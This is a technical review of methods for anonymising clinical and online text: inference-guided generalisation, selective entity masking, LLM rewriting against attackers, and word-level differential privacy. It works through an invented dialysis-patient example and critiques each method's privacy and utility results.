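### Choosing a replacement by trying to undo it

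A person can choose sensible levels of generalisation for one sentence, but a clinic with thousands of letters needs software. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, INTACT, which starts from details that a person or a detector has already marked. It replaces names and code numbers with numbered labels and uses simple rules to shorten dates, for instance to month and year. For everything else it works in two stages, using a language model first to propose generalisations and then to try to infer the original details from them.

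First, the model receives the sentence with the detail in brackets and lists five broader terms for it, from most to least specific. In one example, the list for "Catholic" runs from "Christian" to "Believer in a particular faith".

The second stage is an inference attack. The model receives the whole altered document with one candidate in place and makes five guesses at the original. A guess succeeds if it shares a word stem with the original or, for names, four consecutive letters. For dates, only a complete match counts. INTACT tests the candidates from most specific to least specific and uses the first one for which all five guesses fail. In the example this is "Monotheist", because the model no longer guessed "Catholic". If the model guesses the original from each of the five candidates, INTACT replaces the detail with a numbered type label.

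Pilán and colleagues tested this on 1,268 European Court of Human Rights cases in which law students had marked the identifying details. With Mistral 7B, a small open model that can run on an organisation's own machine, INTACT kept the most specific candidate for 53% of the details and fell back to a label for 22%.

A human evaluator then judged a sample of replacements and found about 93% of INTACT's truthful, against 20% of the realistic substitutes that GPT-3.5 produced through Presidio. Those substitutes turned Turkish, Polish and British defendants into Brazilians, Canadians and Mexicans. Only 81% of INTACT's replacements were broader than the original. For "unemployed", the model produced "out of work" and "jobless", which are true but just as specific.

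The comparison below uses a subset of 127 cases. To test privacy, a classifier had to name the person each altered document was about. It was trained on other parts of the rulings about 254 people, including all 127 in the subset.

| Replacement | Meaning preserved | Grouping preserved | Cases matched to the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 77.7% | 30.2% | 14 of 127 |
| Type labels | 84.8% | 64.2% | 17 of 127 |
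| Realistic substitutes (GPT-3.5) | 85.8% | 66.0% | 15 of 127 |
| INTACT | 88.5% | 80.0% | 16 of 127 |
| Most specific candidate every time | 91.3% | 89.9% | 18 of 127 |

"Meaning preserved" compares each replacement with its original and gives more weight to details that are hard to predict. "Grouping preserved" measures how far clustering software sorts the altered documents into the same groups as the originals. Generalisation clearly beats labels and deletion on both measures. The privacy results differ by at most four cases, which is too few to rank the methods. The results here also give little support for the attack stage, which reduced the number of matched cases by two and lowered both utility scores. INTACT had the best grouping score on the full collection, but neither measure involves finding a passage or answering a question from it.

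On the full collection, the classifier matched about 9% of INTACT's documents, less than one percentage point more than after deletion. Pilán and colleagues equate this with $k = 11$, because a one-in-eleven chance is about 9%. But the 9% is an average over all the documents, so some people could be easy to identify and others hidden among hundreds, whereas k-anonymity in a table sets a minimum for everyone.

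INTACT gives no guarantee in advance, as Pilán and colleagues acknowledge, and its protection depends on what the attacking model learned in training. If Harrow Bay is too small to appear in Mistral's training data, the model will not guess it even from a very specific replacement, though any local resident would. A stronger current model would probably guess more of the original details than Mistral 7B did. The attacks are also slow. On one graphics card, proposing candidates for 127 documents took about three hours, and the attacks took 15 to 20 times as long, or more than 20 minutes per document.

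### Generalising only some of the details

INTACT replaces every marked detail, with no regard to whether the search needs it. Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Entities are Created Equal*, designed TRIP-RAG for document stores, where replacing everything can make a passage impossible to find. It gives each detected entity $e$ a priority score and replaces only those above a threshold $\tau$:

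$$\Psi = \alpha\,S_{\text{priv}} - \beta\,S_{\text{retr}} - \gamma\,S_{\text{knw}}.$$

The first term, marginal privacy risk, is how much the risk score of the whole text drops when the software masks that one entity:

$$S_{\text{priv}}(e) = f(T) - f(T_e),$$

where $T$ is the text, $T_e$ is the text with $e$ masked, and $f$ is a small language model that Zhu and colleagues trained on snippets scored by two annotators. Their scale puts names and phone numbers at 0.7 to 1.0, exact ages at 0.4 to 0.7, diagnoses and broad regions at 0.1 to 0.4, and common drug names below 0.1.

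The other two terms count against replacing an entity. Topical relevance, $S_{\text{retr}}$, is high when the entity's embedding is close to the whole text's, which suggests that people will search for the passage by that entity. Knowledge divergence, $S_{\text{knw}}$, measures how far the text's embedding moves when the software masks the entity. Zhu and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.4$ because a $\gamma/\beta$ ratio of 0.8 gave the best answers in their tests.

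Here is how the formula could treat two entities in the Okafor sentence, with invented values for the three terms:

| Entity | $S_{\text{priv}}$ | $S_{\text{retr}}$ | $S_{\text{knw}}$ | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow Bay | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 − 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.22 |
| Amlodipine | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.05 − 0.35 − 0.24 = −0.54 |

Zhu and colleagues use a threshold of 0.0526 for a collection of doctor-patient conversations. At that threshold, TRIP-RAG would replace the town and keep the drug, which is what the clinic wants. They use 0.2675 for a collection of workplace emails, which would leave the town in place. To set a threshold, they have a language model read a few samples and pick out the entities that need hiding, then look at those entities' scores.

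An entity's usefulness can also outweigh its risk. If Harrow Bay were as relevant to the topic as amlodipine, at 0.70, its score would fall to 0.02 and the town would stay in the text, although it would identify Marta Okafor just as well. Scoring entities one at a time can understate their risk too. Masking the town may barely lower the overall risk while her name is still in the sentence, and masking the name may not lower it much while the town is there. Each could get a low score because the other still identifies her. Zhu and colleagues aim to keep the risk of the finished text under a limit, but their procedure only compares each entity's score with the threshold and never checks the finished text.

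TRIP-RAG replaces details with type labels written out in words. In Zhu and colleagues' example, "32 year old male" becomes "a certain age a gender", while the names of the medicines stay. TRIP-RAG therefore hides only some details, but unlike INTACT, it doesn't look for an informative level of detail between the original and the type label. In their tests, it kept more of the original search results than replacing every entity did.

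### What the security proof assumes

Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that an attacker can't recover the entities TRIP-RAG has replaced. It takes the form of a game. A challenger picks two entities and a random bit, uses the bit to choose which entity goes into a text, generalises it and shows the result to the attacker, who must say which entity it was. The argument has four premises:

1. The two texts are identical except for the one entity.
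2. Both entities belong to the same class, such as people's names.
3. Both score above the threshold, so TRIP-RAG replaces either one.
4. The replacement depends only on the class.

Both texts therefore become the same string of words. The attacker's view is then independent of the bit, so no method of guessing can be right more than half the time.

If TRIP-RAG replaces the name but keeps the town, "Marta Okafor, who runs the only dialysis unit in Harrow Bay" becomes "a person, who runs the only dialysis unit in Harrow Bay". The same clause with an invented name, Ines Calloway, becomes identical text, as the proof requires. An attacker can still find the real name on the unit's staff page.

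Bayes' rule shows where the game and the attack differ. Write $c$ for the untouched text around the entity. The probability that the hidden entity is $e$ is

$$P(e \mid c) = \frac{P(e)\,P(c \mid e)}{\sum_{e'} P(e')\,P(c \mid e')}.$$

In the game, the random bit makes $P(e)$ equal for the two candidates. The challenger puts both into the same surrounding text, so $P(c \mid e)$ is also equal, and each candidate has probability one half. In Harrow Bay, $P(c \mid e)$ is zero for everyone who doesn't run the dialysis unit, so the probability for Marta Okafor, who runs it, is 1.

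Zhu and colleagues do define a broader threat, in which the attacker may use the remaining context and wins by reliably inferring a protected entity. They connect it to the game by arguing that anyone who can reconstruct the entity can also tell the two texts apart. That argument fails when the attacker has the staff page. An attacker who always answers "Marta Okafor" is right every time about the real document but has no advantage in the game, where half the texts put Ines Calloway in a job she doesn't hold. Zhu and colleagues also rely on the large number of names that a label can stand for, but only one of those names fits the untouched clause.

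Replacing the town as well would help, but the detector may miss the clause about the unit, and a reader who knows which clinic the letters came from can often work out the town. Lison and colleagues argue that any model of an attacker should include the background knowledge available to them, but the game in the proof gives the attacker none.

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, tested an attacking system that searched a collection of background documents for relevant passages and used them to fill in masked details one after another in biographies, court rulings and clinical notes. It recovered up to 80% of the masked details, and its accuracy rose with the amount of background knowledge.

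## Rewriting passages with a language model

INTACT and TRIP-RAG change only the details that a person or a detector has marked and leave the rest of the text alone. An LLM rewriting a passage can change any part of it, including words that don't look like identifiers.

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online comment whose writer had walked over to see the "left shark thing" live after final exams. The comment doesn't name a place, so a detector finds nothing to mark. But the shark was a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so a well-informed reader or a language model can work out that the writer lived there.

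### Five procedures under one name

Researchers use "paraphrasing" and "rewriting" for procedures that protect people to very different degrees.

| Procedure | What the language model does |
|---|---|
| One-shot paraphrase | Restates the passage once |
| Extraction | Picks out the relevant points and discards the rest |
| Rewriting against an attacker | Rewrites repeatedly, each time after a model has tried to guess personal attributes from the current version |
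| Regeneration | Summarises a record under set headings, writes a new record from the summary, and revises it until a privacy check passes |
| Masking and reconstruction | Finds the risky stretches of text and writes replacements for those alone |

Methods called "paraphrasing" don't always restate the whole text. *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares its method with a baseline called "paraphrase", but the baseline's prompt tells the model to extract the significant parts of a retrieved passage, filter out the rest and reword some sentences. A poor result for that baseline is evidence about extraction and doesn't show what a full restatement would do.

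Extraction keeps the details that the model considers relevant. If the model is extracting to answer the dose question, it might reduce the Okafor sentence to "A transplant patient started amlodipine 5 mg", which is nearly harmless. For the name question, it would probably produce "Marta Okafor takes amlodipine".

### Rewriting in one pass

All the rewrites of the Okafor sentence in this section are constructed examples of what a model could plausibly write. A plain instruction to paraphrase might give this:

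> Marta Okafor, the 41-year-old head of Harrow Bay's only dialysis unit, received a new kidney on 12 February 2025 and began taking 5 mg of amlodipine on 3 March 2025.

Paraphrasing can change almost every word of a text while hiding little of the personal information in it. Staab and colleagues found that Dipper, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters, improved privacy only slightly and did a lot of damage to the text. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) repeated the comparison on 723 synthetic online comments, with a newer model, GLM-5, as the attacker. GLM-5 correctly guessed 62.0% of the writers' personal attributes from the original comments and 53.8% from Dipper's versions. Dipper also added more invented content than most of the purpose-built anonymisers.

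A more careful instruction would have the model hide the patient's identity and keep all the medical detail:

> A 41-year-old woman who manages the only dialysis unit in a coastal town received a kidney transplant on 12 February 2025 and began amlodipine 5 mg on 3 March 2025.

The name and the town are gone, but only six women in their forties run dialysis units on the invented coast from the previous section, and an exact age narrows those six to one or two.

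### Rewriting against an attacker

Staab and colleagues had a second model look for what the first one had missed. Their procedure starts with the text $t_0$ and a list of attributes to protect. In round $i$, an inference model $M_{\text{inf}}$ tries to guess each attribute from the current text and explains its reasoning. An anonymising model $M_{\text{anon}}$ then receives the guesses $A_i$ and changes the words that led to them:

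$$A_i = M_{\text{inf}}(t_i), \qquad t_{i+1} = M_{\text{anon}}(t_i, A_i).$$

The loop stops when the inference model can no longer guess anything on the list, or after a fixed number of rounds. Both models receive only the current version of the text, so the inference model can't use details that an earlier round removed.

The main test used real Reddit comments from 426 people, with labels for eight attributes: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. GPT-4 was the final attacker.

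| Text given to the final attacker | Attributes guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Original comments | 86.7% |
| After masking by Microsoft's Azure detector | 66.3% |
| After three rounds with GPT-4 | 45.3% |
| After five rounds with GPT-4 | 41.6% |

GPT-4 hid more personal information in two rounds of rewriting with the attacker's guesses than in five rounds without them. The loop was better at removing narrow facts, which do most to identify someone, than broad ones. The final attacker named the right city in 24.6% of cases after Azure's masking. After three rounds of the loop, it named the right city in 1.3% of cases but still named the right country in 46.1%. Some of the remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes, such as guessing that a writer who discussed lipstick shades was a woman.

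Fifty people rated samples of the output. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave GPT-4's versions 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for Azure's. GPT-4's meaning score fell from 0.79 after one round of rewriting to 0.67 after three. Losing some meaning may be acceptable in an online comment, but in a prescription the lost details could include the dose. Staab and colleagues suggest that patient records may be better suited to masking, which leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

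On the Okafor sentence, the inference model would at first guess everything easily. The next version might be:

> A health-care manager in her forties had a kidney transplant on 12 February 2025 and started amlodipine 5 mg on 3 March 2025.

Sex, rough age and occupation are still there, so the anonymising model tries again:

> A patient had a kidney transplant on 12 February 2025 and started amlodipine 5 mg on 3 March 2025.

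The attacker now finds nothing on its list and the loop ends. The dates survive because treatment dates are not among the eight attributes. If the clinic adds them, a further round might produce this:

> A patient had a kidney transplant and started amlodipine 5 mg a few weeks later.

| Constructed rewrite | Dose | Name | Interval | Who could still find her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | 5 mg | Amlodipine | 19 | Anyone |
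| One pass, keeping medical detail | 5 mg | No answer | 19 | Anyone who looks up who runs the units |
| Loop with the eight attributes | 5 mg | No answer | 19 | Someone with dated hospital records |
| Loop with treatment dates added | 5 mg | No answer | "A few weeks" | Hardly anyone |

For this sentence, the list of attributes matters more than the number of rounds. The loop removes whatever the attacker is told to look for, and other details remain only by chance or because the model avoids unnecessary changes.

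### Rebuilding a record from its main points

Zeng and colleagues designed their method, SAGE, for document stores. It writes a new record for each original in five steps:

1. A model reads five sample records and names the attributes that matter in the collection. For conversations between doctors and patients it chose ten, including symptoms, medical history, recent events and treatment.
2. For each record, a model summarises the content under each attribute.
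3. A model writes a new record from that summary, without the original text.
4. A privacy agent, which is a model with a checklist, compares the new record with the original. It looks for direct identifiers, sensitive attributes, clues that public information could complete, links to other datasets and ways to reconstruct the original.
5. If the privacy agent finds a problem, a rewriting agent revises the record and sends it back. This continues until the privacy agent approves, which took about three or four rounds on average.

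Steps 1 to 3 determine which details can remain. The rewrite omits any detail that fits none of the headings, whether or not it identifies anyone. "Kidney transplant" belongs under medical history and "amlodipine 5 mg" under treatment, but the 19 days remain only if the model includes the dates under recent events.

The privacy agent can then remove more. Its checklist counts health status as a sensitive attribute, so an agent that applied it literally would flag the transplant itself. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, the original record describes a pregnant 25-year-old, married for five years, who had lost her right fallopian tube after an ectopic pregnancy. The first three steps dropped the length of the marriage, and the agents made the other details less specific. A doctor advising this patient would want to know about the earlier ectopic pregnancy because it is a strong risk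 factor for another, though Zeng and colleagues argue that such details may not be needed for a diagnosis.

SAGE searches the original records and uses the rewritten version of each one it finds, so the originals stay in the store. In tests, answers based on the rewritten records were about as good as those based on the originals, and extraction attacks obtained almost nothing.

### Masking first, then filling the gaps

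A model that rewrites a whole passage can damage any part of it, including parts that posed no privacy risk. AURA, which Li, Wen and Li (2026) present in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, rewrites only the risky parts.

A model with web search first works out what is risky in the particular text, starting from Staab and colleagues' eight attributes and adding any others that could identify this person. For the Okafor sentence, it might add "kidney patient who runs a dialysis unit" and the treatment dates. It also summarises what makes the text useful, such as its themes, reasoning and order of events.

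AURA then runs the loop of guessing and rewriting, but only to find out where the problems are. Software compares the final rewrite with the original, and every stretch that differs becomes a numbered mask:

> [MASK_1] had a kidney transplant [MASK_2] and was started on amlodipine 5 mg [MASK_3].

A model then writes several sets of replacements for the masks. The unmasked words stay the same, so the model can lose the dose only if the loop altered it, which would have masked it.

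Finally, AURA scores each candidate $n$ in three ways. $C_n$ counts the items on a checklist for which the text is still too specific, $S_n$ adds up how badly each attribute still leaks, and $L_n$ measures the useful content lost. AURA discards candidates with $C_n$ above a limit $C_{\max}$, picks the lowest $S_n$ among the rest, and uses $L_n$ only to break ties. If no candidate meets the limit, it takes the one with the lowest $C_n$ and settles ties by $S_n$ and then $L_n$. With invented scores and a limit of 1, the choice could look like this:

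| Candidate | $C_n$ | $S_n$ | $L_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman in her forties who runs a dialysis unit had a kidney transplant in February 2025 and was started on amlodipine 5 mg in March 2025. | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| A woman who works in health care had a kidney transplant in early 2025 and was started on amlodipine 5 mg 19 days later. | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| An adult had a kidney transplant some time ago and was started on amlodipine 5 mg within weeks. | 0 | 1 | 4 |

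AURA would choose the last candidate, although the middle one answers the interval question and leaks only slightly more. A clinic that needed intervals would have to change the selection rule. When AURA used its longer, text-specific attribute lists, search agents could re-identify between 0 and 7 of 53 interviewees, depending on the attacker and the rewriting model.

### Lost doses, invented facts and surviving clues

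Rewriting can make a text less accurate without making it look damaged. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) broke rewritten clinical notes into single facts and checked them against the originals. For notes of over 2,000 words, about 90% of the facts in one set of rewrites were correct, but the rewrites contained only 31% of the facts in the originals. Checking only whether the rewritten statements were true would have missed most of this loss. Rewriting chunk by chunk raised the share of original facts kept to 79%, while the share of correct facts fell slightly, to 87%.

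Models also add information. In the same evaluation, they sometimes made up names and dates in notes from which these had already been removed, and they confused blood pressure values with breathing rates. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), models turned patients' own accounts into clinical descriptions and filled in what such descriptions normally contain. In two groups of accounts, 29% and 19% of the rewrites contained a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that the patient had never given, and stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies" were common.

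If a model added details to the Okafor sentence, it would probably write something like "started amlodipine 5 mg once daily for high blood pressure". The original gives neither the frequency nor the reason, but most doctors would expect both, so a reader would be unlikely to question them. Software can compare the numbers in a rewrite with those in the original, which would catch a missing "5 mg" or an added "10 mg" but not the invented diagnosis.

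Researchers have seldom measured this kind of damage in de-identified notes. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a survey of LLM de-identification for clinical text, found only one earlier study that checked how much clinical information survived.

Instructions to preserve content reduce these losses but also leave identifying clues in the text. Li and colleagues tested two one-shot prompts on interviews with 53 people whom a search agent had already re-identified. GPT-5.1 with web search identified 12 of them after a rewrite with a minimal prompt, and 24 after a rewrite with a detailed prompt that set out what to change and what to preserve. It identified 26 after redaction with Presidio. The detailed prompt kept 96.5% of the content that Li and colleagues wanted to preserve, compared with 87.0% for the minimal one.

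A clue can also survive a change of wording. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three models had to hide that the writer of a comment had been to university, which the phrase "uni days" gave away. The attacker still guessed correctly when one model changed the phrase to "school days" and another to "academic days", but not when the third changed it to "weekdays".

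### Facts spread over several documents

All the procedures so far treat one text at a time. Suppose one letter in the clinic's store mentions that Marta Okafor runs the dialysis unit, and another mentions that the unit's manager had a kidney transplant. A model that receives both letters can connect her name with the transplant, even though neither letter does so on its own.

*Learning to Erase Private Knowledge from Multi-Documents for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Eraser4RAG, a rewriter meant to remove private facts that can be pieced together from several documents. Software extracts facts from all the retrieved documents as triples, such as [Marta Okafor, runs, dialysis unit], and joins them into one graph. Each triple is classed as private or public. A small model, Flan-T5, then rewrites each document, given both sets of triples,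 so it can remove a link that is harmless in its own document but completes a private fact when combined with others.

Wang and colleagues trained the rewriter with the reward

$$R = r_{\text{pub}} \cdot e^{-p\, r_{\text{pri}}},$$

where $r_{\text{pub}}$ and $r_{\text{pri}}$ are the shares of public and private triples that survive, and $p$ rises from 20 to 40 during training. A rewrite that keeps 80% of the public triples and no private ones scores 0.8. If it also keeps 10% of the private ones, its score drops to about 0.11 at $p = 20$ and 0.015 at $p = 40$.

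Eraser4RAG was tested on document sets where a private fact removed from one document could still be inferred from the others. After it rewrote the documents, 21% to 33% of private entity pairs were still connected through a chain of remaining facts, compared with 37% to 38% after GPT-4o rewrote each document using that document's own lists. In a separate set of hard cases, where a private and a public fact shared an entity, only 44% to 48% of the public facts remained. Answer accuracy fell less sharply, from 42.9% to 38.7% on one set of general-knowledge questions, and barely changed on another.

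The documents came from Wikipedia, and software chose the private facts at random, so the test shows whether the method can remove a given fact but not whether anyone could list the facts a clinic needs to remove. The graph also covers only the documents retrieved for one question, so someone who asks two questions and gets a different letter each time can still combine a fact from each.

### The rewriting model reads the original

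A model has to receive the original letter in order to rewrite it. Staab and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4, and SAGE used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by default, all of which run on OpenAI's machines. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, call this a privacy paradox, because people have to disclose the raw text to an outside company in order to protect it. This disclosure happens even if every attack on the rewritten text fails. Rewriting a document store in advance can disclose more text than not rewriting it, because the company that does the rewriting receives every letter and not just the retrieved passages.

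The usual way to avoid sending the original text to an outside model is to rewrite it with an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, on the organisation's own machines. But an organisation with a capable local model could also use it to answer the questions and send nothing out. Local rewriting is therefore most useful where an outside model answers much better, or where the people asking shouldn't see who the documents are about.

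Large open models were already close to hosted ones in 2024, when Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters nearly matched GPT-4 in Staab and colleagues' loop. Small models had trouble preserving meaning. Duan and colleagues ran the loop on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which needs only about 4 GB of graphics memory in compressed form. It hid attributes well but removed most of the text's meaning. The small attacker often reported clues that weren't there, so the anonymising model deleted harmless text.

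Their remedy, RLAA, adds a step in which the same small model, as arbitrator, rates each of the attacker's guesses as high, medium, low or invalid. Weakly supported guesses trigger no edit, and the loop stops when no valid guesses remain. Checking a claim is easier for a small model than coming up with a correct one. Measured against human judgements, the arbitrator recognised 95% of the real leaks, but only 58% of the guesses it accepted were real leaks.

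| Rewriter in Duan and colleagues' test | Attributes guessed | Meaning kept, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | 44.4% | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B, plain loop | 19.5% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, hosted, plain loop | 20.6% | 5.4 |
| Llama 3 8B with arbitrator | 21.3% | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, hosted, with arbitrator | 20.9% | 7.8 |

On synthetic online conversations, the small model with the arbitrator came close to a model about 80 times its size. On 885 real posts in which people disclosed health conditions, this setup hid more than the hosted plain loop (11.4% guessed against 16.6%) but kept somewhat less meaning (6.9 against 7.5).

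### Training and instructing smaller models

In *AgentStealth*, Shao, Pu and colleagues (2025) trained the small model itself, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in three stages. First, the much larger DeepSeek-V3 ran the loop of attacks and rewrites on synthetic comments and kept notes on why some rewrites had failed and later ones succeeded. In one case, it changed "travelling with my husband" to "travelling with a partner", from which the attacker still inferred a relationship, and then to "travelling with others", which left the attacker unsure. If a round damaged the text too much, the next prompt included a warning. Shao and colleagues then trained the small model on the resulting rewrites and attacks. Finally, the model practised rewriting against its own attacks, with equal reward for hiding attributes and preserving the text.

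On 200 synthetic texts, the attacker's first guess was wrong for 63.7% of attributes when the trained model rewrote the texts, up from 56.7% when the untrained model rewrote them in Staab and colleagues' loop. The figure was 66.4% with DeepSeek-V3. Most of the gain came from learning from the larger model's examples, since the small model had already reached 62.6% before the last training stage.

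In GRASP, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh rely more heavily on practice. When they rewarded the model only for making its attacker guess wrong, it learned to disguise clues just enough to fool that attacker, and a stronger attacker recovered them. Without a length limit, it produced nearly empty texts. The final version penalises the model whenever the attacker guesses confidently, right or wrong, and rejects rewrites shorter than half or longer than twice the original length.

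At its best overall setting, GRASP cut correct guesses to 26.0%, against 36.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Staab and colleagues' loop, but it preserved less meaning, scoring 0.61 against 0.76. On harder texts, where the clues were in the context, the overall scores were nearly equal. A full round took 13.8 seconds on the local machine, against 3.4 to 5.6 seconds for the hosted systems. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained and tested the model on the same eight attributes as Staab and colleagues, and note that its performance on other attributes, such as health status, is unknown.

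Loiseau and colleagues used software to improve the model's instructions without changing the model itself. The search starts from the bare prompt "Given the field 'text', produce the field 'anonymized text'." A model tries the prompt on a few examples and proposes a revision based on the privacy and utility scores. The software keeps prompts that no other prompt beats on both scores. Later rounds add explanations of what went wrong. The search needs 111 examples for training and 111 for checking, and it produces several prompts that strike different balances between privacy and utility.

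For medical exam cases, the winning prompt for Qwen3-30B, an open model, tells it to keep every fact essential to the diagnosis, generalise age and location, and change the writing style aggressively. With this prompt, Qwen3-30B scored 24.6 for privacy, which here measures only how far the writing style changed, and 45.9% of diagnoses were correct. Both results are practically the same as those of GPT-5 in Staab and colleagues' loop. With the bare prompt, 58.6% of diagnoses were correct, so even an explicit instruction to keep the diagnostic facts didn't prevent a large loss. On synthetic comments, Qwen3-30B was far behind GPT-5 in privacy. The attacker failed on 22.5% of Qwen3-30B's texts and 64.0% of GPT-5's, but Qwen3-30B kept much more of the wording.

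The size of the model and the procedure both affect how well local rewriting works. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) found that local models with 7 to 20 billion parameters caught 99% of identifiers when they only had to substitute them, but needed much more computation than rule-based tools. SAGE uses a model to condense a record and write it afresh. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did either step, the answers were worse than with no retrieved text. AURA did as well with two open Qwen3.5 models as with GPT-4.1, but in that test the Qwen models ran on a hosting service, and a DeepSeek model with web search listed the risky attributes. A clinic would have to move both steps in-house, and any web search about "the only dialysis unit in Harrow Bay" would still send that clue outside.

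## Randomly perturbing words under differential privacy

Unlike the rewriting loops, which test a text against one particular model, differential privacy limits how much any reader can learn from an output, whatever that reader already knows. To do this, software has to choose its output partly at random, so it will sometimes write something false.

### A limit on what one word reveals

A survey can use a coin flip to protect people's answers to embarrassing questions. Each respondent flips a coin in private, answers truthfully on heads, and picks yes or no at random on tails. People whose true answer is yes then say yes three times in four, and the others say yes one time in four. A reported yes makes a true yes more likely, but the respondent can always say it was random.

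Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, use this scheme, randomised response, as a basic example of local differential privacy. "Local" means that the randomising happens before the data leaves its owner. A random procedure $M$ satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any output $z$,

$$\Pr[M(x)=z] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=z].$$

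No output may be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one input as under another. In the survey the ratio is three, so ε is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The parameter ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values protect better.

The same factor limits how much an output can shift a reader's odds. Suppose a reader thinks a patient is equally likely to be taking amlodipine or ramipril, and then sees "amlodipine" in a perturbed text. At ε = 1 the reader can be at most 73% sure that the patient takes amlodipine, at ε = 5 99.3%, and at ε = 10 99.995%.

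For words, the software needs a list of $k$ candidates. In k-ary randomised response it keeps the true word with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+k-1}$$

and otherwise picks one of the other $k-1$ words at random. Each wrong word has probability $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+k-1)$, so the ratio between the true word and any other is exactly $e^{\varepsilon}$.

| ε | True word survives, 1,000 candidates | True word survives, 10 candidates |
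|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 23.2% |
| 5 | 12.9% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 99.96% |

With 1,000 candidate words, almost all of the text is wrong at ε = 1, and half the words survive at about ε = 6.9. At ε = 10, almost all of the original text remains, including the names.

### Protection that weakens with distance

Swapping words for arbitrary others ruins a text, so most word-level methods use a looser standard, metric differential privacy. It multiplies ε by a distance $d$ between the two inputs:

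$$\Pr[M(x)=z] \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')=z].$$

The distance usually comes from word embeddings, which place words with similar meanings close together. If $d$ is always 1, the formula is the same as for ordinary local differential privacy. Suppose amlodipine is 0.5 away from felodipine, a related drug, and 10 away from "bicycle". At ε = 2, the limit on the ratio is $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, for the two drugs, and $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, for amlodipine and "bicycle". A reader of the perturbed text has trouble telling which blood-pressure drug the patient takes but can easily tell that it is a drug.

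In a clinic's text, the most likely replacement for amlodipine is a similar drug, which is also the mistake a reader is least likely to notice.

### Budgets add up

If software perturbs each word of an $n$-word text independently, the ratios multiply:

$$\frac{\Pr[M(x)=z]}{\Pr[M(x')=z]} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Pr[M(x_i)=z_i]}{\Pr[M(x'_i)=z_i]} \le e^{n\varepsilon}.$$

When words are perturbed separately, their privacy budgets add up, which is called composition. A hundred words at ε = 10 each have a total budget of 1,000. Since $e^{1000}$ is a number with 435 digits, the guarantee puts no useful limit on what the output can reveal. To keep the total at 10, each word would get a budget of 0.1. With 1,000 candidates, the true word would then be kept 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.10% if the replacement were chosen at random.

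The total of 1,000 applies to two texts that differ in every word, while the limit for two texts that differ only in the dose is still $e^{10}$. The relevant total depends on how many words the secret affects. A dose is one word, but whether the patient is Marta Okafor or someone else affects the name, age, town, job and dates.

Repeated mentions also weaken the protection because their privacy budgets add up. If 20 letters mention the same drug and the software perturbs each mention independently at ε = 5, the budgets total 100. The true name will appear two or three times on average, while any particular wrong name will probably not appear at all.

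A related rule, post-processing, lets the clinic edit a randomised text in any way without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as nobody consults the original again.

### Five ways to choose the replacement

**1-Diffractor** (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2024) puts the vocabulary in a list and replaces each word with the one a random number of places away. The list starts with a random word, followed by the word with the nearest embedding, then the nearest unused word to that one, and so on. A shift of $s$ places has a probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon |s|}$, so small shifts are the most likely. The software can also use several lists, built from different embedding models, and pick one of the results at random. 1-Diffractor is more than 15 times as fast as earlier methods because it adds noise to one number instead of the hundreds in a word embedding.

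**DP-MLM** (Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues, 2024) replaces words using RoBERTa, a masked language model trained to fill gaps from the words on both sides. It hides one word at a time, and RoBERTa scores every entry in its vocabulary as a possible replacement. The input also includes the original sentence, which keeps the replacements close in meaning. In one example, "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "The kitten slept on the pillow". Without the original sentence in the input, it becomes "A boy sat across the bench".

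The software clips RoBERTa's scores to a range of width $\Delta$ and draws a word with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/T}$, where the temperature $T$ is $2\Delta/\varepsilon$. The best word can therefore be at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$ times as likely as the worst. RoBERTa's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, so the best word has at most a 0.3% chance of being drawn at ε = 10 and at most an 84% chance at ε = 25. This helps explain why Meisenbacher and colleagues tested budgets from 10 to 250 per word. On a sentence-similarity test, the score was 84.6 with the original text, 6.1 at ε = 10 and 60.8 at ε = 250. A budget of 250 per word adds up to 5,000 for a 20-word sentence. The software also leaves common words such as "the" unchanged.

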